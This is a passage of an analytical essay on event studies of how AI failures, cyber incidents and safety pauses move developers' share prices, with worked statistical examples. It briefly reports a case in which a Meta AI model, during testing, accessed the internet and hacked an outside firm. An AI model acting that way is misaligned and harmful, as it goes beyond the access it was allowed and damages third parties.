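A share price may reflect little of the harm a developer causes. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases an AI agent that does $10 billion of damage to companies that are not its customers. If investors see a 10 per cent chance that courts will make the developer pay for half of the damage, the expected cost is $500 million, or 0.1 per cent of its value. If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal returns is 1.5 per cent, an event study would almost certainly not detect so small a fall. Even if courts were certain to make the developer pay in full, its shares should fall by only 2 per cent, which is still too little to be statistically significant.

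In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against outsiders than for wrongs against customers and investors, because the market already punishes firms for the latter. If AI developers faced such penalties, their share prices would reflect more of the harm their systems do, and the same failure would cause a larger fall.

A developer that harms outsiders can also lose business if customers fear they could be next. After Meta's disclosure, Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, that corporate buyers were examining AI providers more closely for security risks. Singh thought Meta could trail the big cloud companies as a result, but that buyers might also turn to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers.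 Meta released such a model soon afterwards. Zoller (2026), in *Meta-Aktie im Plus*, linked demand for open models partly to the recent security incidents, including Meta's own, and reported that Meta's shares rose by as much as 1.56 per cent on the release.

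## Event studies that pool many AI failures and cyber incidents

Alphabet's $100 billion fall in market value over Bard and the calm trading in Meta's shares after its model's break-in are single cases, and unrelated news may have distorted either. Averaging the reactions to many failures reduces this problem. A few researchers have done so for AI, mostly with small samples. Research on cyber incidents goes back to 2003 and uses larger samples. It shows how much the average depends on the choice of events and the statistical test.

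### What averaging removes

In a single case, unrelated news can easily account for most of the abnormal return. Across many cases it should push prices up about as often as down, so it shrinks towards zero in the average. If a single CAR has a standard deviation of σ and the n events are independent, then

standard error of the average = σ/√n

If a share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, its three-day abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.6 per cent. A single failure would then have to move the share by 5.1 per cent over three days to be statistically significant, while an average move of 0.51 per cent would be enough across 100 such failures.

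Pooling many events averages out other news only if that news is unrelated to the failures. If companies tend to reveal failures together with weak results, the average includes the effect of the weak results, however many events the researcher adds. Developers also often withdraw or restrict a product within days of its failure, so the average reaction combines the cost of the failure with the cost of the safety measure.

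The formula also assumes that the events are independent and that shares are no more volatile around a failure than at other times. The hardest condition to meet is that the sample has to represent failures in general.

### Studies of AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) pooled 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures lowered the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures caused larger losses than older ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

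This order fits the British evidence that companies lose reputation when they wrong their customers but not when they wrong outsiders. Inaccurate answers harm customers, while the victim of an unfair algorithm is often an outsider, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. But the ranking may not be reliable. Four equal groups would have 30 failures each, and with the three-day standard deviation above, a difference between two groups would have to be 1.3 percentage points to be significant. Types next to each other in the ranking could easily change places in another sample.

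*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger effect, an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04 per cent across five American companies. That is more than half of the 38 per cent that companies lost on average when American authorities pursued them for misstating their accounts, and it is hard to believe that a typical AI incident at a bank is half as damaging as accounting fraud.

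Ordinary price variation cannot explain an average loss this large, even with only five companies, but a crisis could. Trouble at one or two of the companies would be enough. If one collapsed and lost 90 per cent while the other four lost 4 per cent each, the average loss would be 21.2 per cent. A general banking panic is a less likely explanation, because Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the financial industry as a whole lost only 0.13 per cent over three days. The companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than those without. The incidents may have caused this weakness, but weak companies may also have more incidents, or their shares may have been falling anyway. The 21 per cent average is therefore a poor guide to what an AI failure costs.

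Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined 31 fines of at least €450,000, imposed from 2020 to 2022 under the European Union's data protection law, and classed them as penalties for unethical uses of AI. Using the market model and a window of 11 trading days, they found only three significant CARs, all falls of 9 to 13 per cent. They concluded that investors do not punish such conduct and that companies consider the fines worth paying.

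Their results do not support such a firm conclusion, because each test covers a single company over a long window. With a daily standard deviation of 2 per cent, an 11-day CAR has to exceed 13 per cent in either direction to be significant. Even the −20 per cent CAR of Ticketmaster UK's parent company was not significant. The 31 published CARs average −2.1 per cent, which is not small. If all 31 are independent, the t value of this average is about −1.7, just short of the usual threshold of −1.96.

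Méndez-Suárez and colleagues include two fines imposed on parts of the retailer Carrefour on the same day, so their sample counts one movement of Carrefour's share price twice. They also date each event by the regulator's decision. Investors may have learned of the misconduct much earlier, in which case the event window misses most of their reaction.

A small average fall in share prices may not be specific to failures. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck looked at 526 AI-related announcements, rather than failures, by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. Shares still fell by an average of 0.176 per cent over three days.

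### Cyber incidents and two corrections

A cyber incident, like an AI failure, can reveal a fault in a company's technology that investors had no way to inspect. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022, selected partly by hand from 106,248 news headlines. The companies' shares fell by an average of 0.89 per cent over the three days centred on the news. By the researchers' calculation, the companies lost $277 billion of market value over the whole period.

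A few very large companies account for much of that total. The mean loss was about $1.7 billion per incident, but the median was $123 million.

The 0.89 per cent figure is also not adjusted for market movements, since it compares each share's return only with that share's own average. Maréchal and colleagues repeated the calculation with a three-factor benchmark, which adjusts for the market, the gap in returns between small and large companies, and the gap between companies with low and high prices relative to their accounting value. The average loss was then 0.74 per cent. They describe their uncorrected results as significant at the 1 per cent level, but the t values they report for the full sample, −1.95 and −1.86, fall short of even the 5 per cent level.

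They then corrected the tests for two problems. One is cross-correlation, which means that different companies' abnormal returns move together. If a fashion for technology shares lifts two companies at once, their returns are partly the same piece of evidence, and a researcher who counts them as two is too confident in the average. When the typical correlation between companies is r, the standard error becomes

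standard error of the average = (σ/√n) × √(1 + (n − 1)r)

Even a tiny correlation matters when the sample is large. The average correlation among the 48 companies with complete price records was 0.012, which raises the standard error by 25 per cent, so the 48 companies provide only as much information as 31 independent ones.

The other problem is event-induced variance, the extra volatility of shares around an event. An ordinary test takes the standard deviation from quiet days, but returns vary more after a hack, when some shares fall sharply and others rise. Suppose 100 incidents have an average return of −0.5 per cent. If the quiet-day standard deviation is 2 per cent, the standard error is 0.2 per cent and t is −2.5. If the standard deviation around the incidents is 4 per cent, t is only −1.25. The correction divides each company's abnormal return by its normal volatility, then measures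 how much the results vary across incidents.

The table shows the t values for the 126 incidents at the 48 companies.

| Test | Share's own average as benchmark (mean CAR −0.88%) | Three-factor benchmark (mean CAR −0.84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −2.26 | −2.58 |
| Corrected for cross-correlation | −0.70 | −2.10 |
| Corrected for cross-correlation and extra volatility | −0.32 | −1.23 |

Cross-correlation matters much more in the middle column because those returns still include market-wide movements, which affect every company. With the three-factor benchmark, the extra volatility has a larger effect than cross-correlation.

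The correction for cross-correlation is probably too strict here, because it suits events that happen on the same day and these incidents are spread over almost nine years. If hackers attack one company in 2015 and another in 2020, the two attacks provide separate evidence even if the companies' shares tend to rise and fall together. But even without the correction, t for the last figure in the table is only about −1.5, which is still not significant.

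The corrections do not change the estimated loss, but they show how uncertain it is. With the three-factor benchmark, the corrected 95 per cent range is roughly from a loss of 2.2 per cent to a gain of 0.5 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with no average effect and with an average loss more than twice the estimate.

Data breaches stood out among the 11 types of incident, with an average loss of 1.3 per cent, or $1.9 billion. The result was significant at the 5 per cent level in one version of the estimate and at the 10 per cent level in the other. A researcher who tests 11 types has a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one significant at the 5 per cent level even if none affects share prices. Still, this finding is more credible than that suggests, because Campbell and colleagues found in 2003 that shares fell significantly after breaches of confidential data but not after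 other breaches.

The evidence on health companies is much weaker. Their reported loss of 5.2 per cent has a t value of −1.59 and seems to be based on about ten incidents. In the other version of the estimate, their figure is positive and the loss appears only when the incident is a data breach.

### The study of 776 attacks

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covered the same years, 2012 to 2022, and did find a significant loss. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali used 776 news reports of attacks on American companies from RepRisk, a commercial database of business misconduct. The shares fell by 0.15 per cent against a three-factor benchmark on the day of the report and by 0.30 per cent over three days. They put these losses at $309 million and $619 million respectively.

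Only the percentage losses can be compared, because the $309 million is an average for one company on one day and the $277 billion is the total for 167 incidents over three days. The loss of 0.30 per cent is less than half the loss of 0.74 per cent, and repeated attacks explain much of the gap. Of the 776 reports, 584 concerned companies that had been attacked before, and those brought an insignificant loss of 0.14 per cent, while the 192 first attacks brought a loss of 0.79 per cent. Maréchal and colleagues kept only the earliest headline about an incident and usually required two months between incidents at the same company, so more of their events were probably surprises. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the effect of fresh news.

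The two studies reach different conclusions about statistical significance mainly because they used different tests. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali describe no correction for cross-correlation or extra volatility. Their three-day result has a t value of −2.22, and a standard error only 13 per cent larger would make it insignificant. In the smaller study, the correction for extra volatility reduced the t value by about 40 per cent. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's larger sample gives a more precise average, but their result would probably still lose significance after a correction of that size.

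Another weakness is that they calculated dollar losses by multiplying the average percentage loss by the companies' average market value, $206 billion. This is correct only if large and small companies lose the same percentage. Suppose a company worth $400 billion loses nothing and one worth $12 billion loses 0.6 per cent. The average percentage loss is 0.3 per cent and the average value is $206 billion, so this method gives an average loss of $618 million, when the true average is $36 million.

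The real sample has the same pattern. After attacks that influential news outlets covered, the smaller half of the companies lost 0.79 per cent over three days, while the larger half lost an insignificant 0.06 per cent. Song and colleagues also found smaller effects at large companies. Applying an average percentage from such studies to a company as big as Alphabet or Microsoft is therefore likely to exaggerate the loss.

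### Many companies on one date

In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied how a single event affected many companies' share prices. The event was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made investors more aware of both the uses and the dangers of AI. They excluded technology companies and sorted the rest by their existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the average CAR was −2.9 per cent for the lowest-rated fifth and about +1.0 per cent for the highest-rated fifth. The link between ratings and returns was stronger at companies with more exposure to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially data privacy and security.

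Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for the poorly rated companies, but options that pay out if those companies' share prices collapse became relatively more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors had raised the discount rate. In a simple model where a company's value is its annual profit divided by the discount rate, raising the rate from 5 to 5.15 per cent lowers the value by 2.9 per cent.

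If investors price in the risk of AI failures before any happen, share prices fall less when a failure does occur, and studies of failures understate the full cost. Consistent with this, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand.

A study of a single date can't average out unrelated news, so anything else that hurt poorly rated companies in those two weeks would appear in the result. Ceccarelli and Wang therefore repeated the test for November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed Sam Altman. Poorly rated companies again did worse, especially those with high exposure to AI. The second date strengthens the evidence, but two dates are still too few to average out much unrelated news.

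AI news that affects many companies at once also complicates ordinary event studies. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that such news can move the index used as the benchmark. Suppose a chatbot's failure lowers its developer's shares by 5 per cent and an index of AI companies by 2 per cent, because investors now trust all chatbots less. Subtracting the index's fall gives an abnormal loss of 3 per cent, which understates the failure's effect. If rivals gain from the failure instead, as Microsoft briefly did when Alphabet's shares fell in February 2023, subtracting the return on an index of rivals exaggerates the loss.

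### How incidents enter the samples

Statistical corrections can't fix an unrepresentative sample. Researchers who study AI failures depend mainly on public databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the two best-known, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as drawing mainly on news and trade media. A third, the AI incidents monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), groups news reports into incidents.

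Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. A failure that no journalist noticed is therefore very unlikely to appear. In finance, for example, *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) searched four databases for the AI incidents it had collected and found none.

The databases also change with their editors' interests. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) states that the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026 do not show how often harm occurs. Many concern Kosovo because Daniel Atherton chose to search the local press there for faked election videos. Another 27 concern scams and impersonation, many of which involve no identifiable publicly traded developer.

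Wrong dates are a further problem because they usually make the measured effect too small, as the three-day window misses the reaction. Allmendinger and colleagues could match only 1,901 incidents to companies with American securities filings from before and after the incident. For 865 of these, they had no date for the start of the harm and used the date in the database instead. Investors may have learned of the failure on a different day from either date.

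Press coverage can also make the effect look too large. Suppose AI failures have no effect on share prices, but a failure is half as likely to enter a database if the developer's shares rise as if they fall. If three-day returns have a standard deviation of 2.6 per cent, the recorded failures would show an average loss of 0.7 per cent, about as large as the loss after cyber incidents. Nobody has shown that coverage of AI failures is this uneven, but a moderate preference for dramatic stories would be enough to produce such a loss.

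Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found a three-day loss of 0.41 per cent for attacks covered by influential outlets, against 0.05 per cent for other attacks. They argue that wide and credible coverage makes investors react more strongly. But influential outlets may choose to cover the attacks that matter most to investors, or those after which the shares have already fallen.

The average loss also tends to be smaller in larger samples:

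| Events | Number | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents at financial companies | 5 companies | −21.04% |
| Data protection fines classed as AI violations | 31 | −2.1% |
| Cyber incidents | 167 | −0.74% |
| News reports of cyber-attacks | 776 | −0.30% |
| News reports of corporate misconduct | 44,859 | −0.08% to −0.12% |

The last row comes from *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026), which covers 2,309 listed American companies from 2007 to 2020. Sample size cannot fully explain the differences between the estimates, because the events and windows also differ. But a large database includes many minor events, while a small sample is more likely to consist of prominent ones. A small study can also detect only large effects, so if researchers and journals prefer to publish significant results, published small studies will tend to overstate the loss.

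## The case that one-day price moves are mostly noise

In the larger pooled studies, share prices fall by less than 1 per cent on average after a cyber incident, yet Alphabet's shares fell by about 8 per cent after the Bard error and by 4.4 per cent after the Gemini pause. One explanation is that these cases became famous because the price happened to move a long way that week. Researchers have developed this argument most carefully in American securities law, where judges also have to decide whether one piece of news moved one company's shares on one day.

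### One company and one day in court

Investors who sue a company for fraud usually claim that false statements kept its share price too high until the truth came out. Their main evidence is an event study of that day. In 2014, in a case against the oil services company Halliburton, the Supreme Court let defendants use their own event studies early in a case to show that the statements had not affected the price.

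Brav and Heaton (2015), in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, point out that economists hardly ever publish such studies themselves. Peer-reviewed journals contain hundreds of event studies of many companies and almost none of a single company. Brav and Heaton see three problems with applying the method to one:

- The test has low statistical power. A single share moves so much on ordinary days that the test misses all but very large effects.
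- Confounding news stays in the estimate, because there are no other companies to average it away.
- Estimates that pass the test tend to be too large. A weak test usually detects a modest effect only when chance or other news has pushed the price in the same direction.

Confounding news can be a problem even when random variation is not. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, by Fisch, Gelbach and Klick, describes a case against Catalyst Pharmaceutical Partners, whose shares rose by 42 per cent on the day of a disputed press release and fell by 42 per cent on the day of the correction. These moves were too large to attribute to ordinary trading, but the company argued that other statements in the same two publications had caused them. The court held that the company had not proved this.

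An event study measures only the net effect of everything investors learned that day. Brav and Heaton complain that some courts still expect experts to divide a price drop precisely between the alleged fraud and other news. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick add that executives who know this have a reason to release bad news alongside unrelated news.

### The smallest loss a test can detect

The power of a test on Alphabet depends on how much its shares normally move. The calculations below assume that its daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 per cent in the year before the Gemini pause. Option prices on the Friday before the fall implied about 1.4 per cent a day, but they covered a period with no quarterly results due, whereas the year before had included some large price moves after results.

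With a standard deviation of 1.7 per cent, an abnormal return has to exceed 1.96 × 1.7 = 3.3 per cent to be statistically significant. For Alphabet, with a market value of $1.8 trillion, that is $60 billion. A true loss of that size would go undetected half the time, because other influences on the price are as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it.

The next table shows how the test would perform for true losses of different sizes if abnormal returns are normally distributed. The last column averages only the falls large enough to be significant, which are the ones a researcher would report.

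| True loss | True loss in dollars | Chance of a significant fall | Average significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2.5% | 4.0% ($71bn) |
| 0.5% | $9bn | 5% | 4.0% ($73bn) |
| 1% | $18bn | 9% | 4.1% ($74bn) |
| 2% | $36bn | 22% | 4.3% ($77bn) |
| 3.3% | $60bn | 50% | 4.7% ($84bn) |
| 4.8% | $86bn | 80% | 5.4% ($96bn) |

Statistically significant falls are almost the same size on average for any true loss from nothing to 2 per cent. If an event really cost Alphabet $18 billion, a researcher who found a significant fall would report a loss of about $74 billion on average, roughly four times the true figure. Alphabet's abnormal loss on 26 February 2024 was 4.06 per cent, or $73 billion, which is typical of a significant result for any true loss in that range.

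Brav and Heaton recommend that experts state the power of their tests and that courts allow for the exaggeration. A simple correction uses what is known about other incidents. Suppose the true effects of AI incidents vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and the share's ordinary abnormal returns have a standard deviation of σ. If both follow the normal distribution, the best estimate is

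corrected effect = measured abnormal return × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If true effects are typically about 1 per cent (τ = 1), Alphabet's 4.06 per cent shrinks to 1.0 per cent, or $19 billion. With τ = 2, it shrinks to 2.4 per cent, or $42 billion. The average effects in the pooled studies are small, which suggests a low τ. But those studies include many incidents that hardly anyone noticed, and the Gemini pictures were front-page news, so a higher τ, and with it a smaller correction, may suit this case better.

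### Ranking the days instead of assuming a bell curve

All these figures assume a normal distribution, but very large moves in a single share are much more common than that distribution predicts. On 25 October 2023, for example, Alphabet's shares fell by 9.51 per cent after disappointing results from its cloud business, as The Asia Business Daily's *Google Alphabet Pulls Nasdaq Down... Plummets Over 9% Amid Cloud Disappointment* reported. Technology shares in general fell that day, but even if the market accounted for 2.5 percentage points of the drop, the remaining 7 points would be 4.1 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a fall that large would occur about once in 200 years. Less than nine months earlier, Alphabet's shares had fallen by 7.7 per cent over Bard.

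When researchers pool hundreds of companies, the average returns closely follow a bell curve even if the individual returns do not. A study of one company on one day has no such average, so the shape of the distribution of its returns matters more. Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single Firm, Single Event Studies*, checked the standard test on a broad range of American shares from 2000 to 2007 and found that it performed poorly on both false alarms and missed effects.

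They propose a replacement called the SQ test, short for sample quantile, which compares the event day directly with the share's other days:

1. Fit the market model to the estimation window, and calculate the abnormal return for every day in it.
2. Sort these abnormal returns from lowest to highest.
3. Find the value that 5 per cent of them lie below. With 250 days, it lies between the 12th and 13th lowest.
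4. Call the event-day fall significant at the 5 per cent level if its abnormal return is lower than that value.

The same ranking gives a p-value, the probability of a fall at least this large on a day when nothing special happened. To calculate it, the researcher counts the days in the window with a lower abnormal return than the event day and divides by the total number of days in the window.

Fisch, Gelbach and Klick apply the test to Halliburton, whose abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.745 per cent. Under the usual calculation, 1.96 × 1.745, a fall must reach 3.42 per cent to be significant. They object that this threshold is too high, because it reserves half of the 5 per cent significance level for unusually large rises, which could never support the investors' claim. Applying the whole 5 per cent to falls reduces the multiplier to 1.645 and the threshold to 2.87 per cent.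 The SQ test, which ranks the returns on the 593 ordinary days in their sample, gives a threshold of 3.08 per cent. A fall of 3 per cent would therefore meet the 2.87 per cent threshold, which assumes that returns follow a bell curve, but would not be significant under the SQ test.

A one-sided test suits a researcher who committed in advance to predicting a fall. It is harder to justify for safety measures, because people may attribute a move in either direction to them. Commentators explained the rise in Anthropic's stock in November 2026 as a reward for caution, and many would presumably have blamed caution for a fall. Anyone who would accept either result as a reaction to the safety measure has to count unusual rises as well as falls.

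The SQ test also needs enough ordinary days for comparison. Anthropic had only five earlier daily returns when it announced its delay. If the announcement had no effect, that day's return would still have had a one-in-six (17 per cent) chance of being the highest of the six, so even a very large rise couldn't be significant at the 5 per cent level. The test needs at least 19 earlier returns to reduce that chance to one in twenty.

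### When ordinary volatility changes

The SQ test does not correct for extra volatility around the event, which also made the losses after cyber incidents look more significant than they were. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick give the example of a share whose standard deviation is usually 1 per cent but 2 per cent on the day of the event. A one-sided test meant to raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time would then raise them 21 per cent of the time. Baker (2016), in *Single-Firm Event Studies, Securities Fraud, and Financial Crisis*, found that standard tests also flagged too many days as significant in share prices from the crisis that began in 2007. The newer variants that Baker tried did not completely remove the bias.

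In the Halliburton case, the result for 4 December 2001 depended on such choices. The fall in the share price that day was significant under both the standard test and the SQ test. But the date was one of six in dispute, and testing six dates raises the chance of a false alarm. After Fisch, Gelbach and Klick corrected for this, the p-value was 7.9 per cent and the fall was no longer significant. When they also allowed for changing volatility, the p-value dropped to 3 per cent. The shares had been relatively calm around that date, which made the fall more unusual. The court had corrected for the six dates without making the other adjustments, and it refused to let investors sue as a group over that date.

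Nguyen and Wolf (2023), in *Single-firm inference in event studies via the permutation test*, propose a later alternative that also doesn't assume returns follow a bell curve. A permutation test reshuffles the returns among the days many times and counts how often chance produces a result as extreme as the event day's. They apply it to cumulative abnormal returns as well as to single days. Their test is valid under more general conditions than earlier tests, but it uses no more data than they do.

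Normal volatility is a poor explanation for the fall in Alphabet's shares on 26 February 2024. The shares were less volatile that month than in the previous year, and the 1.4 per cent daily volatility implied by option prices includes movements of the whole market, which abnormal returns exclude. Removing those movements from the volatility as well makes the fall 2.9 standard deviations instead of 2.4.

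### Where 26 February ranks

Alphabet's fall on 26 February was its second-largest in a year, according to *Alphabet, Google's parent company, faces $90 billion market value fall* (Dan-Awoh, 2024), which credits Forbes. Its fall in October 2023 was larger. If only that one day out of 250 was worse, the p-value is 1/250, or 0.4 per cent.

The press ranking may be slightly too high. Alphabet's shares ended January 2024 at $140.10, 8.7 per cent below that month's highest close, according to Convex Trade, so another steep fall may have occurred only weeks before. An estimation window starting in early February 2023 would also include the Bard episode. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) reported a further drop of as much as 5.1 per cent during trading on the day after the Bard fall.

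Dan-Awoh's ranking also uses plain price changes, while the SQ test requires abnormal returns. Adjusting for the market would probably make the 26 February fall look larger relative to the October one, because the market hardly moved on 26 February, while technology shares in general dropped on the day of the October fall. None of these corrections changes the result, because the February fall would not be significant only if at least 13 of the 250 days had been worse.

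So 26 February was very unlikely to have been an ordinary day for Alphabet's shares. A defender of the noise explanation has to argue instead that the test is misleading because of how people chose that day.

### Choosing the day after seeing the price

A significance test assumes that the researcher picks the date before looking at the price. For the Gemini pause, that date was Thursday 22 February. With a daily standard deviation of 1.7 per cent, Alphabet's abnormal return against the S&P 500 has a t value of −0.6 for that day and −0.5 for Thursday and Friday together. Neither is close to significant. The result is significant only if the test uses Monday instead, and the main reason to choose Monday is that the shares fell that day.

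Statisticians can correct for a search of this kind if they know how many days were candidates. If each day has a probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in k independent days is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table gives the corrected p-value for 26 February under two assumptions about when observers would have blamed Gemini for a fall, either on any of the six trading days from the pause or at any time in the month after it.

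| Worse days in the previous 250 | p-value for Monday alone | Any of six days | Any of 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 7.0% | 22% |

The fall remains fairly unusual after a correction for six days, but not after a correction for a month. Six days seems the fairer choice here. Complaints about Gemini were still spreading on Monday and analysts were writing about them, so it was easy to connect the fall with Gemini. A fall a month later would have been harder to connect with it.

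Correcting for the choice of Gemini itself is harder. Lawyers choose cases in a similar way. *Event Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) describes a common pattern in which a disaster such as a wildfire or a plane crash strikes a company, its share price falls sharply, and a law firm sues, claiming the company concealed the risk. If the share price doesn't fall, investors have no loss to sue over, so a collection of such lawsuits would make disasters look more costly to shareholders than they usually are.

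Journalists who write about a fall also need a cause, and they can nearly always find one at a large technology company. Worry about Alphabet's position in AI began before the pictures appeared and outlasted the controversy over them. At the end of that week, Tom Graff of the investment firm Facet told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that Alphabet's falling behind in AI was a "clear and present danger". Alphabet's shares were down for the year, while an index of the seven largest technology companies had gained about 15 per cent. A fall on almost any day that winter could have prompted an article about Google's troubles with AI.

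Large falls in a share price often coincide with bad news that didn't cause them. Suppose newspapers carry a story about Google's problems with AI on one trading day in five, and Alphabet's five worst days of the year are unrelated to these stories. The probability that at least one of the five falls on a day with such a story is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Reporters could then accurately write that the shares plunged amid concern about Google's AI, even though that concern didn't cause the fall.

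### A hundred harmless incidents

The same reasoning applies to a search through many companies. Suppose 100 AI incidents have no effect at all on their developers' share prices, and a researcher tests each of them on its first day at the 5 per cent level:

expected false alarms = 100 × 0.05 = 5

If 100 harmless incidents are each tested at the 5 per cent level, an average of 2.5 will show a significant rise by chance and 2.5 a significant fall. The probability of at least one significant fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 92 per cent. If the researcher may pick the worst of the first three days, the expected number of incidents with a significant fall increases to 7.3.

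False alarms also look expensive, because only large moves pass the test. For companies as large and volatile as Alphabet, the average false fall would be 4 per cent, or $71 billion. The 2.5 expected falls would add up to almost $180 billion of apparent losses from incidents that cost shareholders nothing. The 2.5 expected rises would offset these losses in a pooled study, but few newspapers would report that an incident had raised a company's value.

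Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies. If all of them had been harmless, about 48 would still have shown a statistically significant fall in share price on the day by chance.

How many significant falls are false alarms depends on how often incidents do real damage. If 10 of every 100 incidents cost the developer 4.8 per cent, the test would detect eight of them, and the other 90 would produce about two false alarms. Nearly four in five significant falls would then be real. If only two in 100 did such damage, just 40 per cent of the significant falls would be real. Because of how incidents enter the databases, no count of them comes close to showing which rate is more accurate.

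### Why a weak test cannot show that nothing happened

Low statistical power also weakens any claim that an incident had no effect. According to the first table in this section, a true loss of $36 billion at Alphabet would not appear as a significant fall nearly four times out of five, so the flat trading after Google's September 2026 disclosure does not rule out a loss of that size.

Fisch, Gelbach and Klick likewise conclude that, as long as judges insist on the 5 per cent level, a significant result is much more informative than an insignificant one. In the cases reviewed in *When Traditional Event Study Is Not Sufficient to Rebut the Basic Presumption* (Pender, Darakananda and colleagues, 2024), 57 per cent of defendants tried to prove that news had not affected their share price, but only 15 per cent submitted an event study and only 3.6 per cent stopped investors from suing as a group.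 Legal rules about who must prove what contribute to this low success rate, so weak statistics don't fully explain it.

The 5 per cent level is also a convention from academic research, where a false discovery may mislead other researchers for years. *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation* argues that this level does not match legal standards of proof, and that it may let even large frauds go unpunished because a test on one company often misses them. American civil courts generally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false, and a result can meet that standard without being statistically significant.

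Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that an incident cost Alphabet nothing and that it cost 2.5 per cent of its market value. The measured abnormal return is −2.5 per cent. With a standard deviation of 1.7 per cent, the t-statistic is −1.5, which is not statistically significant. But if returns are normally distributed, a real loss makes this return 2.9 times as likely as no loss does, so the investor should raise the probability of a real loss from 50 to about 75 per cent.

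The evidence for 26 February is stronger than that, and noise is a much better reason to doubt the dollar figure than to doubt that Gemini affected the price at all. With no correction for how people chose the day, the 95 per cent range for Alphabet's abnormal loss runs from 0.7 to 7.4 per cent, or about $13 billion to $133 billion. Even the low end is about a hundred times the $120 million that Google would have lost if a million subscribers had left for the six months of the pause.

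## How to separate the cost of a measure, the cost of a failure and noise

Noise alone is unlikely to explain Alphabet's fall on 26 February 2024, but researchers cannot tell from the price whether investors sold because of the pictures, the pause or something they inferred from both. To separate these causes, a researcher has to list the components of a price change and then find cases where some of them are missing.

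### What goes into one price change

The change in a developer's market value around a safety measure is a sum of five parts:

change in value = −M − F + A + R + N

- M is the profit the company gives up because of the measure.
- F is what the failure would have cost shareholders if the company had done nothing about it.
- A is the harm to shareholders that the measure avoids, such as lawsuits or lost customers.
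- R is the value of what the news reveals about the company, which can be positive or negative.
- N is confounding news and noise.

An event study measures only the combined effect of the measure, the failure and noise. The invented figures below show how two opposite accounts of the Gemini episode can add up to the same $80 billion loss.

| Part | Expensive pause | Expensive failure |
|---|---|---|
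| Cost of the measure (−M) | −$70bn | −$1bn |
| Cost of the failure (−F) | −$10bn | −$50bn |
| Harm avoided (+A) | +$5bn | +$20bn |
| What the news reveals (R) | −$5bn | −$40bn |
| Other news and noise (N) | $0 | −$9bn |
| Total | −$80bn | −$80bn |

Google's share price would be the same whether the pause or the failure was expensive, so it can't show whether Google should have paused the feature or left it running. In the first case, the pause cost shareholders a net $65 billion; in the second, it saved them a net $19 billion.

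R is the hardest to classify because it can be counted as a cost of either the failure or the measure. Investors may learn from the pictures that Gemini is unreliable, or from the pause that Google will be slower with all its AI products. They may also take the pause as a sign that Google's engineers have found worse faults than the public has seen. In that case the pause triggers the fall in the share price, but investors are reacting to bad news about the product.

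### When investors see the event coming

A price change also understates the full effect of anything that investors partly expected. Langer and Lemoine (2020), in *What Were the Odds?*, derive the size of the error. Let p be the probability that investors give to a pause on the day before the announcement. The company's value that day is an average of its value with a pause and its value without one, weighted by p and 1 − p. When the company announces the pause, its value moves to the first of these, so

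observed change = (1 − p) × full effect

A researcher can recover the full effect by dividing the observed change by 1 − p. For example, a developer might be worth $500 billion without a pause, and a pause might reduce that by $20 billion. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the share's abnormal returns ordinarily have a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, or $7.5 billion.

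| Probability of a pause (p) | Fall if the company pauses | Rise if it rules out a pause | Standard error of the estimated full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20bn | $0 | $7.5bn |
| 50% | $10bn | $10bn | $15bn |
| 80% | $4bn | $16bn | $38bn |
| 95% | $1bn | $19bn | $150bn |

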